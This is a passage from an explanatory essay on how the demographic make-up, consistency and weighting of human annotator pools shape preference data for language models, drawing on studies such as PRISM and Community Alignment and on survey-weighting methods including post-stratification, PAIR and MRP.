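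Sandstrom recommends probability samples for policy decisions but thinks convenience samples can be good enough for low-stakes decisions and simple tests of one version against another. A developer could reasonably apply the same distinction. Checking whether a new model gives clearer answers than an old one is closer to a simple test, while estimating the share of users who want brief answers requires a sample that represents users.

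Researchers could compare the tastes of annotators and the public directly by showing both groups the same pairs of answers, with enough pairs per person to identify individual tastes. Even if they learned each person's type exactly, they would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that a type makes up 40% of one group and 50% of the other. The surveys in Oregon and Michigan had more people than that but asked each person for only one choice.

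## Does the make-up of the annotator pool change what is learned from language-model feedback?

The main studies of chatbot feedback compare groups of people within online samples, rather than comparing a convenience sample with a probability sample as the Oregon and Michigan surveys did. They still help show whether groups of annotators judge responses differently, how well recorded characteristics predict an individual's judgements, and whether a different pool would favour a different response or model.

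Age can be a poor predictor of each person's preference and still affect which answer a pool of annotators favours. Suppose 55% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer a thorough answer about a wine stain to a brief one, and the two groups are equally large. Knowing someone's age raises the chance of guessing their preference correctly from 50% to only 55%, and age explains just 1% of the variation between people. Yet a pool of young annotators would favour the thorough answer, and a pool of older ones the brief answer.

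### PRISM and its participants

PRISM was the first large preference dataset to include online samples matched to a census. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. For the UK and the US, they used samples of at least 300 people matched to simplified census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they set quotas so that each region of the world had a similar number of participants.

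Participants wrote their own prompts. The researchers asked each to hold two conversations on anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. At the start of each conversation, up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

A quota-matched sample from a paid platform is not a probability sample, and people who had not joined Prolific could not take part. Even on the matched characteristics, the UK and US samples differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the researchers only partly corrected these differences. By late 2023, 84% of all participants had used a language model, either directly or inside another product. Quotas on age, ethnicity and gender would not make that share match the population's.

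PRISM also can't show whether Anna or Ben is more typical, because the researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer.

### Do groups judge responses differently?

PRISM's participants rated how important various qualities of a response were to them. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, found that these ratings differed most by religion, location and ethnicity, especially for values, creativity, safety and diversity. They then used the scores participants gave to actual responses to measure how often each of nine published reward models ranked two responses in the same order as the participant did, and compared the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

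| Characteristic | Gap between highest and lowest group, across nine reward models |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 |

This measure tends to exaggerate differences when a characteristic has many categories, some with few members. If several small groups all had the same true rate of agreement, the highest and lowest observed rates would still differ by chance. For one of the reward models, a 10.1-point gap by religion was not statistically significant.

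Groups also asked about different things. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people. A reward model might therefore predict one group's preferences less accurately because it is worse at scoring replies on the topics that group raises more often, even if all groups would judge the same reply the same way.

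Content moderation allows a cleaner comparison, because different people label the same texts. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed how annotators labelled tweets as sexist or not sexist. Compared with White annotators, Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist, and Latino annotators had about half the odds. Men and women labelled tweets similarly.

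AI labelers' judgements may also be closer to those of some groups than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' moderation judgements with those of individual annotators and counted how many people in each group were among the quarter of annotators nearest to each model. In three of its four analyses, the models were consistently furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and nearest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. In the fourth, the pattern varied by model. Replacing human annotators with AI labelers could therefore shift the pool towards some groups' judgements, although content moderation may be a poor guide to preferences between helpful answers.

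### How well do characteristics predict an individual's judgements?

Despite the large odds ratio, the annotators' characteristics explained little of the variation in the tweet labels. About 92% of the variation was between tweets, and the other 8% came from demographics and unexplained differences combined. The difference between Black and White annotators matters mainly for borderline tweets. If White annotators have a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, Black annotators, whose odds are 5.5 times higher, have an 85% chance. But if White annotators have a 1% chance, Black annotators have about a 5% chance, and if White annotators have a 99% chance, Black annotators have a 99.8% chance.

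Chatbot replies leave more room for differences in taste. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, conducted by the polling company YouGov. The paper calls the samples nationally representative, meaning that they matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the replies to express opposing values, such as tradition and secular reason, or a balance between them.

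Within every country, people's choices vary widely around the balanced position, so knowing someone's country leaves much of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation would appear even if nobody had a preference, because each person saw only about seven prompts for each of the two pairs of opposing values in the main analysis. If people chose at random among the three edited replies, scored 0, 0.5 and 1, about a quarter of them would average below 0.3 or above 0.7.

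Zhang and colleagues also released Community Alignment, a preference dataset with more judgements per person. They hired 3,603 annotators in the same five countries through a data-labelling platform, rather than using the YouGov respondents, and collected 233,319 comparisons. (*MixDPO*, discussed earlier, reports 3,196 annotators.) A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but the researchers avoid calling it representative. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to estimate individual tastes.

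In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate taste vector to the choices of each of 2,387 Community Alignment annotators. They found that these people disagreed about the direction of their preferences, whereas people in data on who should receive a donated kidney differed mostly in how strongly they held similar preferences. The individual estimates for Community Alignment must be noisy, since each taste vector has 15 weights and a typical annotator made only 67 comparisons. Some people with similar tastes will therefore look opposed by chance.

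### Would the same person answer the same way twice?

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator had rated identical replies from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They judged that 25 of the cases reflected no real preference. They classed another 14 as preferences formed on the spot, such as when someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

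It is harder to tell how common this is. The paper's main text reports large inconsistencies in more than 5% of annotators, while a check in its appendix counts 24,138 similar pairs of PRISM ratings, about 55%, as inconsistent. Only 44 of those inconsistent pairs had an identical prompt, reply and model. The rest differed in at least one of these, and a consistent person could well rate two different replies 15 points apart.

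The researchers also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. The researchers judged that three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. When the same person rated both requests in a pair, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other in the pair.

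To compare annotators, the researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random

An inconsistency value near 1 means that the person's ratings within the theme vary as much as their ratings of unrelated requests. Most annotators averaged below 1. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half.

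Filtering therefore changed some labels. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and labelled a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority label for 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The paper's summary reports that filtering changed 18.6% of labels, but the separate counts are more informative because they show that keeping either half changes some labels. Splitting the annotators at random would probably also change a few labels where opinion was close.

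The filter may also remove real differences in taste. Suppose five requests about self-harm range from a worried parent's question to a plea for dangerous instructions. A strict annotator who rates them all between 90 and 100 looks very consistent. Another who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 looks less consistent, even if they would give the same ratings next week. This could partly explain why the "inconsistent" annotators were more permissive. A developer who dropped them would be selecting on taste, much as the Oregon researchers may have done when they removed people who distrusted the state.

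Ghafouri and colleagues found no clear effect of personal characteristics on inconsistency among 97 PluriHarms annotators. They tested ethnicity, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures. In their model, about 11% of the remaining variation was between annotators and about half was between themes. Inconsistency therefore seems to depend more on the topic than on the person, and excluding particular groups would not remove it.

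### What instability does to a taste distribution

Unstable answers can make people look more different than they are. Suppose people's lasting tastes for some kind of reply have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each person's ratings vary around their usual rating with a standard deviation of 20. With one rating per person, the observed variance is 10² + 20² = 500, and only a fifth of it reflects lasting differences. With 20 ratings per person, the variance of their averages is 10² + 20²/20 = 120, and more than four-fifths of it reflects lasting differences.

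The same arithmetic affects estimates of how much demographics explain. If age accounted for half of the lasting differences, it would account for only 10% of the variation in single ratings. A low figure can therefore mean either that age is unrelated to taste or that the ratings are too unstable to show the relationship.

A mixed logit partly separates inconsistent answers from differences in taste, because its random error terms absorb inconsistencies that are independent from one choice to the next. But a mood or a reading of the word "helpful" that lasts for a whole session can still appear in the estimates as taste. Repeating some comparisons on another day would help to separate these temporary effects from stable preferences.

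Ghafouri and colleagues' regression concerns who is inconsistent, so it doesn't show that demographics fail to predict preferences. But together with the wide variation within countries, it suggests that a developer could match its annotator pool to the census and still not know whose preferences differ or which differences will last.

### Does a different pool pick a different winner?

Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models by participants' ratings, first for everyone and then by group. Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among US participants. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral's model of the same size rose seven places among participants in Africa. These shifts may be partly noise, since random samples of 100 participants barely separated the top ten models.

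The topic also affected how well a model did. A model called Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones. So when annotators write their own prompts, changing the pool changes the prompts as well as the people judging the responses.

The researchers also simulated how the choice of sample affects users. They drew a sample of participants, picked the model those participants rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited a wider group. Larger samples generally led to better choices. In the US, 100 men tended to choose a worse model for the population than 100 people from the full census-matched sample. But 100 white participants appeared to choose a better model for the population as a whole than the mixed sample did, while leaving non-white participants worse off. A representative pool therefore doesn't always pick the model with the highest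 average rating, and a model with a high average rating can still be worse for a minority.

A larger comparison found the clearest differences by age. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the UK and US through Prolific, their employer, to compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among older people in both countries.

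A developer who asked only young Americans would therefore have picked a different winner. But with the results weighted to match census data, Gemini had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall. Lower in the ranking, many models were statistically indistinguishable, so a shift of two or three places could reflect a tiny difference in quality. The study also collected only about one comparison per participant, too few to show how much people of the same age differ.

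### When the pool should matter little

Wojtowicz and colleagues' analysis helps to explain when the pool matters. For a reward model whose scores are weighted sums of features, training on pooled comparisons stops when

Σ_z q(z) [ μ(z) − P(z) ] α(z) = 0

Here z is a comparison, q(z) is how often it appears, and μ(z) is the share of judgements that favour the first answer. P(z) is the reward model's prediction of that share, and α(z) is the difference between the two answers' features. The annotators affect the reward model only through μ(z), so two pools with the same μ(z) for every comparison produce the same reward model, whatever their ages or nationalities.

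With two types of people, raising type B's share of the pool changes μ(z) by that increase multiplied by the difference between the types' chances of picking the first answer. In the earlier example, raising type B's share from 40% to 80% moved support for the thorough answer from 45% to 64%, enough to change the winner. If instead one answer would save the shirt and the other would ruin it, and type A people pick the good answer 95% of the time and type B people 97%, the same change in the pool moves support only from 95.8% to 96.6%.

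PRISM offers some evidence of such agreement. Participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, and the averages were between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Their ratings varied more on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. OpenAI's screened and unscreened contractors both preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, which fits this pattern.

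None of these studies ran the more direct test of changing the pool while people judged answers to questions with known solutions. People who agree that accuracy matters may also fail to notice mistakes. Petrova and colleagues cite research in which human feedback under-reported factual errors and favoured assertive answers. For a medical question, replacing lay annotators with doctors could change the result a great deal because of doctors' knowledge rather than their preferences.

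The make-up of the pool can also seem unimportant because the answers being compared are too similar. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and had an AI judge pick whichever reply better matched one chosen value, such as tradition, which amounted to replacing all the annotators with people who shared that value. When the judge chose among PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models, fine-tuning barely moved the trained models towards the chosen value. When it chose among four deliberately varied replies written by one model, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions on that value about 70% to 90% of the time. In the formula, α(z) is close to zero for any feature that both answers share, so comparing them gives almost no information about how much people like that feature. Even a perfect probability sample could not show how many people want a traditional answer if none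 of the answers were traditional.

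## Which population should the distribution describe?

A developer who wanted representative annotators would first have to decide whom they should represent. PRISM's American sample roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but chatbot users tend to be younger. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 66% of those under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 or over. A sample that matches the census on age therefore has too many older people to represent chatbot users.

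At least four targets are plausible:

| Target | Sampling frame | Reliable totals | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holders | The developer's list of accounts | Number of accounts, by language and amount of use | Many people ignore invitations |
| Conversations | The developer's logs | Number of conversations, by topic and length | It is unclear what counts as one conversation |
| Everyone affected, including non-users | None | None | Nobody knows who belongs |
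| The public of a country | Postal addresses, for example | Census figures | Few people respond, and many don't use chatbots |

### Account holders

A developer already has a sampling frame for its account holders. It could pick 2,000 accounts at random, so that it knows every account's chance of selection, and show each person the same pairs of answers. Anthropic (2026) began a monthly survey in April 2026 that invites a small random group of people whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old. The survey asks about their work, but similar invitations could ask people to compare answers instead.

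Even if a study invited everyone in its population, many would refuse. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview in December 2025, and 80,508 people took part. Inviting everyone avoids sampling error, but it doesn't control who accepts. Anthropic cautions that the participants were active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it.

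Most people selected for the monthly survey are invited by a banner they see when they open Claude, so even a random draw of accounts can produce a sample with too many heavy users. The developer can check for this because its records show how much the people who didn't answer use Claude.

Accounts don't correspond exactly to people, either. One person may have two accounts, a family may share one, and someone who uses the model through another company's app may have none. Published figures on users may also exclude some groups. For example, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans and leaves out users under 18.

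Developers also have different users. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and 6% use Claude. A national survey of 5,119 adults would therefore include only about 300 Claude users, and Anthropic could reach far more through its own list of users.

### Conversations

A developer might care more about the number of answers people like than the number of satisfied users. The target population is then the set of conversations, and the logs are the sampling frame. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified messages by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Their analysis covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

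Totals like these can show whether annotators' prompts resemble the prompts people ordinarily write. PRISM's design devoted two-thirds of conversations to values or controversial topics, probably a much larger share than in everyday use.

A person has to judge the answers in each conversation, and the obvious choice is the user who asked. If a developer samples conversations at random and asks their users to judge, people enter the sample in proportion to how many conversations they have with the model.

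Counting conversations instead of people can reverse the result. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 users, 60 of type A (brief answers) and 40 of type B (thorough ones). Each type A user has one conversation a day and each type B user has three, so type B users have 120 of the 180 daily conversations, or 67%. As before, 45% of people would pick the thorough answer if each judged one pair, but 58% of the picks would be for the thorough answer if users judged one pair in every conversation. Even with a perfect random sample of accounts, the developer would still have to decide whether the distribution should describe people or conversations.

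Real use is probably more uneven than this. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 25% of American adults use chatbots several times a week or less, 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly. Suppose these groups have 2, 7, 21 and 70 conversations a week. The almost constant users are then about 8% of all users but have 44% of the conversations. The weekly numbers are guesses, but any plausible ones would give heavy users a disproportionate share.

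Heavy users also differ from other users in recorded characteristics such as gender. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of men and 47% of women used chatbots, but that 27% of men used them daily, compared with 20% of women. A sample of American users would therefore be fairly balanced by gender, but a sample of their conversations would probably include more from men than from women.

Published statistics can blur the difference between counting people and counting uses. OpenAI (2026) reported that users under 35 sent the largest share of messages in the first quarter of the year, but this does not establish that they were the largest group of users.

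Counting messages can also give a different result from counting conversations. If type B's conversations contained twice as many messages as type A's, type B would account for 80% of messages. Newer products make the unit harder to define. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a shift from chats towards long tasks that the model carries out largely by itself. Sampling theory can't determine whether a three-hour programming task should count as much as a question about a wine stain.

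One reason to count conversations is that someone who uses a chatbot all day is more affected by its style than someone who opens it once a month. But how much people use a chatbot depends partly on whether they like it. If type A users have few conversations because they find the answers too long, counting conversations gives them less influence over answer length. It also gives newcomers less weight. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

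### Everyone affected

A chatbot can affect people who never use it, such as a patient whose doctor consults it or the victim of a scam it helped write. There is no list or census of these people. Researchers who estimate how much people value a cleaner river have a similar problem, but they can use the river's location to start deciding whom to survey.

About half of American adults don't use chatbots. According to Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten of these non-users say lack of interest is a major reason, and about seven in ten say they are unlikely to start within a year.

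Non-users have little reason to care whether Anna gets a long answer about her shirt, but they have as much reason as anyone to care whether a chatbot helps a fraudster. A developer could therefore leave them out when estimating preferences about response length and still need their views on dangerous requests. The closest practical substitute for everyone affected is usually a country's public, which includes non-users but leaves out people affected in other countries.

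### The public of a country

The public is the easiest of the four targets for an outside researcher to sample. Pew recruits its panel by writing to random addresses from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the American population. Pew then weights the answers to match census figures on characteristics such as age and education, and figures from other sources on religion, party and internet use.

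The weak point of Pew's probability sample is its low response rate. In the February 2026 survey, 87% of the panel members Pew invited took part. But only 12% of the people originally contacted had answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to join the panel had agreed, and 40% of those were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%. Pew knows each address's chance of receiving a letter, but it must rely on weighting to make up for the other 97%.

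Developers sometimes survey the public as well. In late 2025, Anthropic asked 51,993 Americans about their hopes for AI. It drew respondents from YouGov, weighted the responses using census data, and calls the survey nationally representative. The sample is ten times the size of Pew's, but it comes from an opt-in panel.

Even a perfectly representative sample of Americans would not describe a global product's users. Half of the people in the sample would not use chatbots, and more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English.

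### What the annotators are for

The right population depends on why the developer is collecting annotations. Under extension, the first of Coyne's three roles, the developer should choose people who will reproduce the designers' judgement. Coyne calls worries about representation "misplaced" in this role. Forty carefully selected people from one town would be fine if they understood the guideline.

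When annotators apply the designers' guideline, a mixing distribution fitted to their choices measures error around the designers' standard. Suppose the designers want a weight of +1 on thoroughness, and the annotators' weights have a mean of +0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the annotators choose as consistently as the designers would, they are applying the guideline a little too weakly on average, and some are further off than others. Better training should narrow the spread, which would be an improvement. But if the developer wanted to know how users' tastes vary, training that narrowed the spread would remove the variation the developer was trying to measure.

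In the second role, annotators provide evidence. They need relevant knowledge if the evidence concerns a fact. To learn a community's views, a developer usually samples that community, and should keep the percentages rather than record only the most common view. Coyne notes that some individuals may be good at judging what others think, which would make a large sample unnecessary. But the developer could verify their skill only by comparing their guesses with a sample of the community.

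In the third role, annotators have authority, which means their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. Coyne argues that a hired annotator has no such authority alone, but that a group chosen at random from the population might, as a kind of "mini-legislature". The developer would also have to consent to the arrangement. Sampling is essential because the group's claim to authority comes from representing everyone else.

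The annotators' role also determines how the developer should check their work. Coyne considers agreement between annotators a sensible test under extension or for evidence about facts, because everyone is aiming at the same answer. It is a poor test under authority or for evidence about community views, since people may disagree for good reasons.

### A dose, a tone and a moral dispute

Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child. There is a correct answer, so Coyne would choose annotators for their knowledge and treat their answers as evidence about a fact. Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes, shows why a representative sample could do harm. If five pharmacists are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 99% of the time. If five members of the public are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only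 32% of the time, and with 101 people this falls to about 2%. A latent class model fitted to a mixed group might find two types of annotator, but they would differ in knowledge rather than taste.

Expertise can come from a person's situation as well as from qualifications. Coyne points out that people in different situations notice different harms when judging whether an answer could harm someone. For that task, the developer needs a wide range of annotators, but each group's share of the annotators doesn't have to match its share of the population. Ten wheelchair users could be more useful for checking travel advice than the one or two a small random sample might include.

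Tone and length are different, because no answer is correct. Coyne sees no moral need to consult anyone else about style and would mostly leave it to the company, which has an interest in how its product speaks to people. Anna and Ben's disagreement about length is a matter of style, so a company that wants a brief chatbot doesn't wrong Ben, and it can hire annotators who will enforce brevity.

However, a company usually chooses a style because it hopes customers will like it. Coyne allows that if the designers aim to follow other people's preferences, the way they select annotators should suit that aim. A company that wants the length its users prefer needs a sample of account holders or conversations, and screening annotators for agreement with its staff would defeat the purpose. Length can also be more than a matter of style, since someone with a reading difficulty may be unable to use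 a full page of advice. That gives them a stronger claim to be heard than a preference would.

A contested moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, is harder. The developer has to decide whether the chatbot should give an opinion, set out both sides or decline to answer. Coyne thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate when reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing independent settles the matter. Extension keeps responsibility with the company but lets a few employees decide how millions of people hear about the issue. For political controversies, Coyne recommends authority.

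A survey might find that 55% of the public want a model to present both sides of an issue. That is good evidence about the public's views, but it doesn't oblige the company to do anything. If the company had promised beforehand to follow the majority, the same people giving the same answers would have had authority over its decision. The sampling could be identical in both cases, so a well-drawn sample cannot by itself show that a model's behaviour has public approval.

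Coyne's idea of drawing annotators from "the general population" is also ambiguous for a product used worldwide. A random sample of Americans has no obvious right to decide for users in Brazil. Refusals may weaken a sample's authority to decide less than they weaken its value as evidence of what the population prefers, since people who decline a fair chance to take part, like people who don't vote, have a weaker complaint about the outcome. But if only 3% respond, it would be hard to claim that they speak for everyone else.

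One comparison can involve several of these questions. If one answer gives the right dose in a full page and another gives the wrong dose in two lines, a vote for the first might reflect knowledge of medicine or a preference for detail. Coyne therefore recommends collecting judgements on separate dimensions and recruiting different annotators for each. Pharmacists could check the dose, while a sample of users chose between long and short versions of the correct answer. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh the dimensions when they conflict.

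## Can weighting or a small probability sample correct an annotator pool?

A developer who has chosen a target population can try to make an existing annotator pool resemble it. Weighting can correct for differences the developer has recorded, such as education, but not for differences in taste between annotators and other people with the same recorded characteristics. A small probability sample can correct for some of those differences in taste if its members also compare answers.

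### Weighting by group

The simplest correction is post-stratification. The developer divides annotators into groups, looks up each group's share of the target population in a source such as a census, and weights the annotators so that the groups match those shares. If W_g is group g's share of the population and f_g(β) is the distribution of tastes within the group, then

f(β) = Σ_g W_g f_g(β)

The census supplies W_g, but the developer has to estimate f_g from the annotators. The weighted estimate is correct if annotators' tastes within each group have the same distribution as the population's and no group is missing from the pool. In the earlier selection formula, this means the chance of becoming an annotator may differ between groups but not between tastes within a group.

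In *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling*, Mercer (2017) calls the condition on tastes "exchangeability" and the condition on missing groups "positivity". A third condition, "composition", is that the mix of groups in the sample matches the population. Weights can restore the right mix if the developer knows each group's share of the population. In *Theory and practice in non-probability surveys*, Mercer, Kreuter and colleagues (2017) drew on fields such as epidemiology and economics, where researchers routinely work with data from outside randomised experiments.

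Suppose half of a population are graduates. Type B, the people who tend to prefer thorough answers, make up 60% of graduates and 20% of everyone else, so 40% overall. The annotator pool is 80% graduates. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each non-graduate gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

| Type B's share | Among graduates | Among others | Overall, unweighted | Overall, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
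| Population | 60% | 20% | 40% | |
| Pool, if selection depends only on education | 60% | 20% | 52% | 40% |
| Pool, if type B is also three times as likely to be selected within each group | 82% | 43% | 74% | 62% |

If selection depends only on education, the weights remove the whole error. In the last row, they reduce the error from 34 points to 22, which is still as large as the typical error of a random sample of five people. Nothing in the annotators' data distinguishes the two cases, so a developer who saw the estimate fall from 74% to 62% might reasonably but wrongly think that weighting had solved the problem.

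Weighting also does little when the recorded characteristic hardly predicts taste, as is often true of demographics. If type B made up 42% of graduates and 38% of others, with the same threefold selection, weighting would move the estimate only from 68% to 67%.

Weighting can also increase the error. Suppose the graduates in the pool are typical of graduates, but the few non-graduates who become annotators are unusually fond of long texts, and 80% of them are type B. The unweighted estimate is then 64% and the weighted one is 70%, further from the true 40%, because weighting gives more influence to the non-graduates, who are the least typical annotators. Mercer reports that in a 2013 comparison, weighting increased the error in 12 of 17 online samples. It helps in other cases. Penn and colleagues, for example, used weights to bring two samples' average values for beach information together.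 Mercer concludes that the choice of characteristics to weight by probably matters most, and that "demographics are probably not enough".

### What the weights cost

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because the result depends heavily on a few people. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

With 80 graduates weighted at 0.625 and 20 others at 2.5, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 156.25. The effective sample size is 100² / 156.25 = 64, so the 100 annotators give about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. This approximation treats taste as unrelated to the weights, so it somewhat understates the effective sample size when education predicts taste as strongly as it does here. If education doesn't predict taste at all, the developer loses precision without removing any bias.

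The loss grows quickly as a group becomes rarer in the pool. If the pool had 99 graduates and one non-graduate, that person would get a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 4. If it had no non-graduates, the developer could estimate the tastes of graduates but would have to guess everyone else's. Many survey analysts cap large weights, which makes the estimate more stable but leaves some of the imbalance in place.

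A large pool can lose some precision and still give a precise estimate, since 10,000 annotators weighted in the same way would have an effective sample size of about 6,400. But the effective sample size from this formula measures only precision, so it would be 6,400 whether the weighted estimate was 40% or 62%.

### PAIR: copying annotations

Most training software expects a list of examples rather than a weighted survey. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, therefore turn the weights into copies. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. If w is an annotator's post-stratification weight, then for each of their annotations

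extra copies = round(K × w) − 1

Multiplying the weights by a constant K before rounding them to whole numbers keeps their ratios roughly intact. In the education example, setting K to 1.6 turns 0.625 and 2.5 into 1 and 4, so the developer adds three copies of each non-graduate's annotations. The copies add no information, because they come from the same 20 people. If some groups make more comparisons per person than others, a developer training a standard reward model should also calculate each group's share of the pool by counting comparisons rather than people.

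Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation built on real labels. They started with 3,000 tweets and 12 annotations of each, and calculated the share of annotators who had marked each tweet as offensive. They then invented a population in which half of the people were more sensitive to offence than this share implied and half were less sensitive, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. From this population they created four training sets:

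| Training set | Less sensitive annotators per tweet | More sensitive annotators per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each counted twice |

They trained a RoBERTa language model on each set and measured its calibration, meaning how closely its predicted probability that a tweet is offensive matched the share of the original annotators who thought so. With the two unbalanced sets, calibration got worse as the difference between the types grew. With PAIR, it stayed close to the result from the representative set.

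The F1 score, which measures how well a model sorts tweets into offensive and inoffensive, barely differed between the four sets because it depends only on which side of a cut-off each prediction falls. If 45% of people find a tweet offensive and the model predicts 30%, the tweet counts as inoffensive either way. A developer who wants to know how many people hold each view needs calibrated predictions, and a test of accuracy alone could miss the bias.

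The results for hate speech were unclear. PAIR did not improve either measure over the unbalanced sets. When each type's chance of marking a tweet as hateful was set 10 to 20 percentage points away from the original share, even the unbalanced sets produced better calibration than the representative one. Eckman and colleagues suspect that hateful labels, which made up only 16.7% of the annotations, were too rare for the imbalance to have a visible effect. On difficult tweets, where 40% to 60% of the original annotators agreed on a label, PAIR again performed about as well as the representative set for both offensive language and hate speech.

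Correction was easier in the simulation than it would be in practice, because PAIR balanced the true types. A real developer would know an annotator's education or age but not how sensitive they are to offence. If the researchers had weighted by a characteristic that only partly predicted sensitivity, some bias would have remained, as in the last row of the education example. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know which characteristics affect annotations and to find reliable population figures for them. They also created only one version of each training set for each size of difference, so chance could explain some of the variation.

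### Using more characteristics

Recording more characteristics makes it more plausible that annotators and non-annotators in the same group have the same tastes, but it also multiplies the number of groups. Five levels of education, six age bands, two genders and 50 states make 3,000 groups, and a pool of 1,000 annotators would leave most of them empty.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) makes this manageable. The analyst fits a model that predicts taste from all the characteristics, then combines each group's answers with the model's prediction for that group. Suppose a group contains four annotators, three of them type B, and the model predicts that 40% of people like them are type B. If the prediction counts as much as 12 annotators, the group's estimate is (3 + 0.4 × 12) / 16, or about 49%. Estimates for larger groups depend less on the prediction. The analyst then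 weights each group's estimate by the group's share of the population, as in ordinary post-stratification.

Mercer describes a well-known survey of 345,000 Xbox users before the 2012 US presidential election. Of these users, 93% were male and only 1% were 65 or older. After adjustment with MRP, the survey's estimate was closer to the national vote than an average of conventional polls. The average error for Barack Obama's share of the vote in individual states was 2.5%.

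The study had several advantages that annotator pools usually lack. Party identification predicts votes very well, and the researchers knew from a 2008 exit poll how common each party's supporters were. The sample was also so large that older respondents, though only 1% of it, numbered about 3,400. There is no equally strong predictor of whether someone wants a long answer, and no census question on it. A developer whose target population is its own account holders has better prospects, since its records show what each person uses the chatbot for and how often. These habits might predict tastes better than age does, and the developer could weight by them if annotators reported the same information about themselves.

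Sometimes only percentages for the target population are available. A company might publish the percentage of its users who are under 35 and the percentage who write in English, but not how many are in both groups. Entropy balancing chooses weights that reproduce these percentages while staying as equal as possible. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) explains that, with enough data, this method gives the right average if either the outcome or the logarithm of the correct weight is a weighted sum of the matched characteristics. Both assumptions can fail if young English speakers are unusually common in the pool and have tastes that neither youth nor language predicts separately.

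MRP and entropy balancing, like post-stratification, depend on the assumption that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same tastes inside and outside the pool.

### Modelling how people enter the pool

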